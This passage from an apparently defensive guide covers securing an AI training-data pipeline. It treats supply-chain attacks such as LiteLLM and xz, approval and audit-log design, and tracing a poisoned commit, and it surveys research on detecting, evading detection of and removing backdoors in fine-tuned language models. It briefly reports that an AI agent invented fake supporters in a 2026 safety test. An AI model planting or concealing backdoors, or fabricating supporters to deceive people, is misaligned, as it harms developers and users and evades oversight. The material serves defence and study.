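Ana's training job requests a particular commit, which protects it from the lookalike repository because a commit from there has a different identifier. Checking LiteLLM's signature could not provide this defence. The defence works only if the GitHub administrator can't edit the list of approved commits. If the training job read the list from a file on `main`, the attacker could add the bad commit to it. The service that starts training jobs should therefore hold the list and accept a new entry only with Ben's signature.

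Detection would probably be slower for a dataset. Machluf was able to report the LiteLLM release 26 minutes after it appeared because anyone can download and inspect a package on PyPI. Ana's dataset is private, so no outside researcher will look at it.

The malware in LiteLLM could also have harmed a data pipeline directly. According to Martin, Microsoft found that it was designed to run whenever Python started, even in a program that never used LiteLLM. If Ana's CI machine had installed version 1.107.0, the attacker could have stolen the job's storage credential. Ana had pinned an older version and its hash, so her job would not have installed the new one automatically.

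### When two approvals count as one

Two-person approval rests on the idea that an attacker will struggle to take over two accounts. Suppose Ana's and Ben's accounts each have a 1% chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Suppose a change needs approval from two accounts, and each account's token has a 1% chance of being stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both tokens is one in 10,000. But if both tokens sit in the same CI system, and the 1% is the chance that somebody breaks into it, a thief who gets one token also gets the other. The chance of losing both is then close to 1%, and requiring two accounts adds almost no protection against this thief.

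Most teams fall somewhere between these extremes. Let c be the chance of a break-in that exposes every approver's account, and q the chance that a thief takes any one account separately when no such break-in occurs. Then

P(one particular account) = c + (1 − c)q

P(both accounts) = c + (1 − c)q²

The table keeps the risk to each account at 1% and varies how much of it comes from the shared system. The last column adds a third approver with the same risk.

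| Chance of a shared break-in | Chance of losing both of two accounts | Chance of losing all three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 0.5% | 0.503% | 0.500% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the second row, only a tenth of each account's risk is shared, yet the chance of losing both accounts is about 11 times what it would be if the risks were independent. Adding a third approver barely lowers that chance. Removing the shared system would reduce it to 0.01% without requiring another reviewer.

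The number of people who can approve matters as well. LiteLLM's relaxed rule accepted any two engineers. In a team of ten with independent risks of 1% each, the chance that a thief gets at least two accounts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.43%

This is 43 times the risk for one named pair. A larger group of approvers shortens the wait for a review but gives a thief more pairs to choose from.

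Stolen accounts are not rare. One attack campaign in November 2026 used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts. A thief who reaches Ana's account is much more likely than chance to reach Ben's too, because colleagues install the same packages, use the same CI system and open each other's files. If the thieves had picked their accounts at random from the more than 180 million developers GitHub counted in 2025, the chance of their getting both Ana's and Ben's would have been about one in 1.4 billion.

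### The xz backdoor

Keeping credentials separate doesn't help if an attacker earns one by legitimate means. The best-known case involved XZ Utils, a file-compression program that most Linux systems include.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful patches. Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid volunteer and had little time for it. In 2022 several other accounts, probably fake ones created for the purpose, complained about the slow pace and pressed him to share the work. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

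In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands remotely through SSH. Jia Tan had hidden the main part in files that looked like test data, where a reviewer would see only meaningless bytes. The script that activated it was in the release files but not in the Git repository.

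Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached the stable releases of the main Linux distributions.

No identity check would have stopped the xz backdoor, because the account and signing key belonged to Jia Tan, who planted it. Comparing the release with the repository could have exposed the extra script. A second maintainer with enough time might also have asked how the test files were made, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

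Applying this lesson to training data is again an inference. Ana's team could refuse any file in the repository that Ben can't read, or require a script that recreates it from readable material. Otherwise, a compressed file of "sample questions" could hold instructions that `generate.py` loads during the full run. Unlike the altered SSH program, altered examples don't slow anything down.

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust, and few attackers could spend that long. Inventing supporters may take much less work now, since an AI agent invented its own during the UK AI Security Institute's test in 2026. Years of good contributions are still some evidence of good faith, but they don't justify letting anyone skip review.

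### Raising the cost of an attack

Ana's team can't prevent every theft, but it can make a single theft less useful.

**Approvals bound to hardware.** Ben could sign each approval with a key stored on a physical device, and the training service could check that signature itself. A thief with Ben's GitHub token could still approve code on GitHub, but the service would refuse the data it generated. An administrator couldn't remove the requirement by changing a setting on GitHub.

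The main objection to such a rule is that people relax it when it slows them down, as LiteLLM's experience illustrates. If the team needs an exception, it should set an end date and require both administrators to agree, so that the exception doesn't become permanent. Ben may also be travelling or lose the device, and a spare solves that problem. Malware on his laptop could trick him into signing the wrong change. To guard against this, he can read the change on a second machine before he signs.

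No single CI job, password manager or laptop should hold credentials for both approvers. The team should also check account recovery, because an administrator who can reset both logins is a single point of failure.

Many companies use single sign-on, where one login service controls every account, so that they can cut off a departing employee at once. Splitting credentials across several systems makes it easier to forget one, and the LiteLLM attack began with a key that nobody had revoked. A reasonable compromise is to use single sign-on for everyday work and keep only the two approval keys outside it. The team then has to remember to revoke those two keys separately when someone leaves.

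**Administrator bypasses should trigger an alarm.** Any change to the branch rules, the CI job's source or the list of approvers should immediately alert both administrators by phone. This is probably the cheapest of the four measures, and in the LiteLLM case it would have given the company up to 91 minutes to respond.

Alarms lose their value if they go off during normal work. If a bot lifted the rules for 20 routine releases a week, the team would get 1,040 alarms a year and soon stop reading them. Routine work should therefore never need a bypass. An attacker with administrator rights may also switch off the alarm or delete the records, as the LiteLLM attacker did with the release runs. To guard against this, the team can send each event straight to a separate service that GitHub administrators can't edit, and raise an alarm when an expected event is missing. Somebody also has to answer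 alarms at night, which is a burden for a team of two.

For large runs, the training service could message Ana and Ben after each approval and wait 24 hours before it starts training. If a thief used Ben's account to approve a change at four in the morning, Ben would have the rest of the day to report that he hadn't approved it. The delay would also give him time to compare the new data with the old.

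Researchers will object that they lose a day and that expensive hardware sits idle. Ana's team can avoid most of this because its full generation run takes two days. If the 24-hour delay starts when Ben approves the code, it will end before the dataset is ready. Cancelling the run would waste computing time, but legitimate changes wouldn't be held up. Teams with faster pipelines would have to wait, so they may want a shorter delay for small runs.

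A delay helps only if someone reads the messages, and it mustn't slow the response to an emergency. Starting a large run should need two people and a day's notice, but either Ana or Ben should be able to stop one immediately.

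## Finding and undoing an unauthorised change

Suppose a thief has copied Ana's signing key and a harmful line has already reached `main`. Signatures and records can no longer prevent the damage, but the team can use them to work out which commits to reread, which datasets to set aside and which models to withdraw. This works only if the records survived the attack and somebody reads them.

### Signs of tampering

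GitHub keeps an audit log of settings changes, API use, and Git events such as pushes and clones, according to its *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*. The table covers an attacker who holds an administrator's token, as LiteLLM's attacker did.

| Sign | Where it appears | Could the attacker erase it? |
|---|---|---|
| A commit with no signature or a new key | The repository | From GitHub, by a force push; not from Ben's copy |
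| A branch rule switched off | Audit log | No, but GitHub drops the entry after 180 days |
| An approval at an odd hour | The pull request | Only by deleting the whole repository |
| Rewritten history | Push records in the audit log; any older copy of the repository | No, but GitHub drops push records after seven days |
| Deleted job records | Audit log; a gap in the run numbers | The job's own logs, yes; the record of the deletion, no |
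| Data whose hash matches no recorded run | A comparison of the storage folder with the attestations | Only by restoring the old data or forging an attestation |

Most of these signs can have innocent causes. Ana gets a new key when she replaces her laptop, and Ben may approve something at 3 a.m. because he is travelling. A rule that someone switched off for ten minutes around a push is much harder to explain.

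The retention periods come from GitHub's *What are audit logs?*. With only seven days of retention, if a thief used Ana's key for 11 days before she noticed, the log would already be missing the pushes from the first four days. Companies on GitHub's enterprise plan can avoid this by streaming the log to their own storage and keeping it as long as they like. The storage should belong to an account that GitHub administrators can't use. *Now you see me GitHub logs*, by the security company Mitiga, warns that the cheaper plans leave gaps that matter in an investigation. A team on one of those plans can use webhooks, which are messages GitHub sends to the team's own server as events happen.

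An attacker with enough access could also pause the stream. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, a paused stream keeps only the last seven days of events, and after three weeks it keeps nothing. A ten-day pause would lose three days of events. GitHub checks every stream daily and emails the owners if one is set up incorrectly (GitHub's *Audit Log Streaming Health Check is Generally Available*, 2024), but the team should still confirm that events keep arriving.

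Somebody also has to read the log promptly. Zanki's report on the jobs that stole LiteLLM's secrets, *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (2026), came out only after the malicious release.

### How a transparency log works

With an ordinary log, readers have to trust the owner not to alter old entries. A transparency log lets them check. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. Suppose the log has four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, and Ben saves the root:

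R₄ = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

A week later the log has eight entries, and the new root is

R₈ = H(R₄, P), where P = H(H(e, f), H(g, h))

To show that the old entries are intact, the operator sends Ben a single hash, P. Ben's computer combines it with the R₄ he saved and compares the result with R₈. If the operator had changed or removed entry b, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to R₄, and the operator couldn't find a P that made the result match R₈. This is called a consistency proof. It takes more hashes when the old log's size isn't a power of two, but about 20 are enough for a log of a million entries.

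The operator could still cheat by showing one version of the log to Ben and another to the training service. Independent witnesses make this harder, because each signs a new root only if it extends the last one that witness signed. Sigstore built witnessing into the second version of its public log, Rekor (Sigstore's *Rekor v2*), and enabled it in November 2025 (Sigstore's *Releases*).

For each signature, Rekor records the hash of the signed file, the signature, and the certificate or public key needed to check it, but not the file itself. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the log is meant to stop anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it. But a thief can skip the log unless the program that checks the signature also requires a log entry. Ana signs her commits with an ordinary SSH key and doesn't use Rekor, so the log would contain no trace of the theft. Her team would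 gain more by logging the attestations that the signing job makes for each dataset.

Rekor accepts any valid signature, including a thief's, so the owner of each identity has to watch for entries they didn't make. Ben could have a program list each day's new entries for `ci-main` and compare them with the runs the CI service recorded. Four entries for three runs would mean that somebody had signed a dataset outside the pipeline. The original Rekor can look up entries by public key or by file, according to Sigstore. The second version publishes the log as static files, so Ben's program would have to download the new entries and search them itself.

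A public log also reveals when a company generates data and which identity signs it. A company that wants to keep this private can run its own copy of Rekor, but then its own administrators control the log. To detect tampering, Ben can email the root to an outside auditor every night. The root reveals nothing about the entries. If an administrator later rewrote the log, the consistency proof from the auditor's copy would fail. Sending out the latest hash from gittuf's log would give similar protection.

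### Revocation and dates

Once Ana reports the theft, the team has to stop accepting her old key. If it is an SSH key, the team can either put it on a revocation list, which makes Git reject everything the key ever signed, or give it an end date in the allowed-signers file.

The team should use the revocation list rather than an end date. An end date would keep Ana's earlier signatures valid, but Git compares it with the date written in the commit, which the thief chooses. In February the thief could sign a commit dated December, and Git would accept it. The revocation list invalidates Ana's earlier signatures too, but this causes little trouble for the CI job, which checks only the commits since the last one it accepted.

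To find out which old signatures made with Ana's stolen key are safe, the team needs to know when someone independent first recorded each one, because the thief couldn't choose that date. The thief can't have made a signature that was recorded before the theft, but either Ana or the thief could have made one recorded later. Ana rarely knows exactly when the theft happened, so she should use the last time she is sure the key was safe as the cutoff.

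A timestamp authority can supply such a date. Ana's software sends it only the hash of her signature, so the authority never sees the commit. The authority returns a signed statement containing the hash and the current time. Ana has to request the timestamp when she signs, because one obtained after the theft can't show that she signed before it.

A log entry can also serve as evidence of when it was made. The original Rekor signed a time for every entry. According to Sigstore, the second version no longer does this, so signing software has to get its timestamps from separate authorities. The order of the entries is still useful without timestamps. If the auditor received a root on 3 January, every entry under that root existed by then.

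GitHub's own records are the easiest for Ana to use because she doesn't have to do anything to create them. GitHub checks each commit's signature once, when somebody pushes it, and permanently stores the result in a record that nobody can edit. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) says that the time of the check appears in a field called `verified_at`. That time depends on GitHub's clock, and the records cover only commits that reached GitHub. The thief's commits get a record too, so the team should look at the time and ignore the "Verified" badge.

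### Tracing 11 days of commits

Suppose malware copied Ana's signing key and GitHub token on 4 January, and she found out on 15 January. Ben has a copy of the repository from 3 January. The dates and figures in this example are invented.

Ana needs a list of everything her key has signed. On a clean machine, she runs

```
git log --all --format='%H %GF %cI'
```

which prints each commit's identifier, the fingerprint of its signing key and its claimed date. She keeps the lines with the stolen key's fingerprint and removes the commits that are already in Ben's copy, since the thief can't have made those. She doesn't filter by the claimed date. The command misses commits on deleted branches, so she also checks the push records in the streamed audit log.

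This leaves 23 commits. Fourteen stayed on experimental branches and nine reached `main`. Ana recognises all but one, which is dated 12 December but has a `verified_at` time of 02:40 on 7 January.

Ben rereads all nine commits on `main`, because the malware could also have altered a file just before Ana signed it. Only the unfamiliar commit is harmful. It added the line to `generate.py` that inserts a sentence into one example in every 4,000. Ben had approved the commit on 8 January as part of a longer pull request and missed the line.

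The team then looks for the runs that used this commit. Each dataset's attestation records the commit that the CI job ran, and `git merge-base --is-ancestor` tests whether the harmful commit is in that commit's history. Every run from `main` after 8 January includes the line until somebody removes it.

| Run | Includes the harmful line? | Dataset | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | No | A (1,024 files) | Model 1 |
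| 9 January | Yes | B (1,024 files) | Model 2, and model 3, which started from model 2 |
| 13 January | Yes | C (1,024 files) | None yet |

The last column also requires an attestation from the training job, which should list the manifest the job read, the model it started from, and the hash of the finished model. Model 3 was not trained on any suspect files, but it is suspect because its attestation lists model 2 as its starting point. The team repeats the search, adding anything made from a suspect item, until it finds nothing new. If the pipeline had used model 2 as a generator or judge, the datasets from those runs would be suspect too.

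The team therefore has to deal with 2,048 files and two models, and it can clear dataset A and model 1.

Without attestations, the team would have to rely on file dates, job logs and people's memories. An attacker can change the dates and delete the logs. The team couldn't show that model 1 was trained on dataset A and not B, or that nobody had changed a setting when starting a run, so it would have to treat all three datasets and all three models as suspect.

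Attestations can't show what the thief read or copied, and they don't cover examples that somebody made in a notebook.

### Finding what the model learned

The team should stop using models 2 and 3 straight away but keep copies for testing.

Ben can delete the harmful line and rerun the later steps on the stored replies. Comparing the result with dataset B shows him exactly which examples were altered, about 250 in all. He can then ask model 2 a thousand questions with and without the inserted sentence. If none of the thousand answers is bad, the true rate of bad answers to that kind of question is probably below 0.3%. The model might still misbehave on some other kind of question.

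If the thief had edited `prompt.txt` instead, nearly every reply would be different and Ben would have no such list. He would have to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger, and ordinary testing is a poor way to do that. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six models by repeatedly feeding each model's answer back to it as the next prompt. This set off a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. At 2.16%, Ben would need about 137 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor, if the attempts were independent. In one of the six models, neither method found anything.

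A scanner from Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), does better on simple triggers. It relies on models often memorising the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, which can make it repeat training text. It collects 510 outputs, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden reply and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered.

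The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in 18. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the triggers were fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak signs of memorisation in a model whose trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter.

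Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. The gap was very large for prompts containing the Harry Potter trigger and smaller but still noticeable for related prompts, so a tester could get a hint without guessing the exact trigger.

Unlike most outside testers, Ana's team knows which model it started from and can compare it with the fine-tuned version. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, and compares this with several clean fine-tunes. On two small models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to keep this measurement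 low, and their backdoors still worked perfectly.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several such methods on versions of one 4-billion-parameter model. The best method listed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. No single method resisted both of the ways an attacker could hide the backdoor. Training the model to behave normally on clean prompts defeated the methods that compare outputs or internal activity, and rearranging the network's hidden units defeated those that compare weights.

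These evasions matter less for Ana, because they require control over the training procedure or the finished weights, and a thief who can edit only `generate.py` controls neither. Ben could reasonably run one method of each kind, but a clean result would not be proof, partly because these experiments used small models.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

If model 2 has a backdoor, the team might try to train it away. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this on an 8-billion-parameter model in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, without using the original trigger. They added a second backdoor and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping the original would disappear too. In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and training the model to ignore it removed almost all of the rest. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a related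 method cut the attack success rate from 95–99% to under 1%.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that removing one backdoor often disabled others, but not those that made the model produce a fixed continuation.

Another approach is unlearning, which means extra training intended to cancel the effect of chosen examples. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), unlearning about 1,000 poisoned examples from a text-summarising model took only 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and barely affected the quality of its summaries. However, *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which models kept their backdoors even after unlearning with the best available methods. Models retrained on clean data did not have the backdoors. Existing methods also quickly become less effective when the team has identified less than 80% of the bad examples, according to *Mitigating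 Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026). To avoid this, Ana would have to find at least 200 of the 250 examples.

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an image classifier and then edited one layer to remove them. Attack success fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but earlier layers still stored the trigger. The backdoor returned after one to ten steps of training on a small set that included a few poisoned images. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside a language model that had stopped responding to it. Nobody has shown that those traces could revive the backdoor, but Ana's team would be taking a risk if it kept training a model repaired this way.

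### Going back to a checkpoint or retraining

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The team can restore the last checkpoint saved before training on any bad data, then continue with clean data. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this as its standard for exact removal because the result is equivalent to a model that was never attacked. However, the team has to repeat the training done after that checkpoint.

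Model 2 would have to repeat almost all of its training. With 250 bad examples scattered at random among the million, the model would on average read the first after about 4,000 examples, so restarting from a checkpoint just before that point would save 0.4% of the work. If all the bad examples were in file 317 and the job read the files in order, a checkpoint from just before that file would save about 31%.

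Checkpoints are more useful between stages. If model 2 started from a general model and was trained on dataset B in its last stage, the team can go back to the general model and repeat only that stage. It should first check the saved model's hash against the record, because the thief may have replaced the file.

Retraining works only if the team removes the bad data. In the image experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed the 10% of poisoned images they had identified and retrained from scratch, and the attack still succeeded between 76% and 100% of the time. If Ana found 25 of her 250 bad examples by reading samples and retrained on everything else, 225 would remain. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 examples, which is close to 225, so the remaining examples could well be enough to plant one again.

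Ana's team should therefore replace dataset B with the clean version that Ben rebuilt from the stored replies, retrain model 2 from the general model, and then repeat the training that produced model 3. The team should also rebuild dataset C the same way before anyone uses it. For a model of this size, retraining is simpler than showing that a repair has worked. A developer that had spent months training on trillions of tokens might have to choose between an older checkpoint and a repaired model that it couldn't fully trust. The records of when each dataset entered training would show how old that checkpoint had to be.
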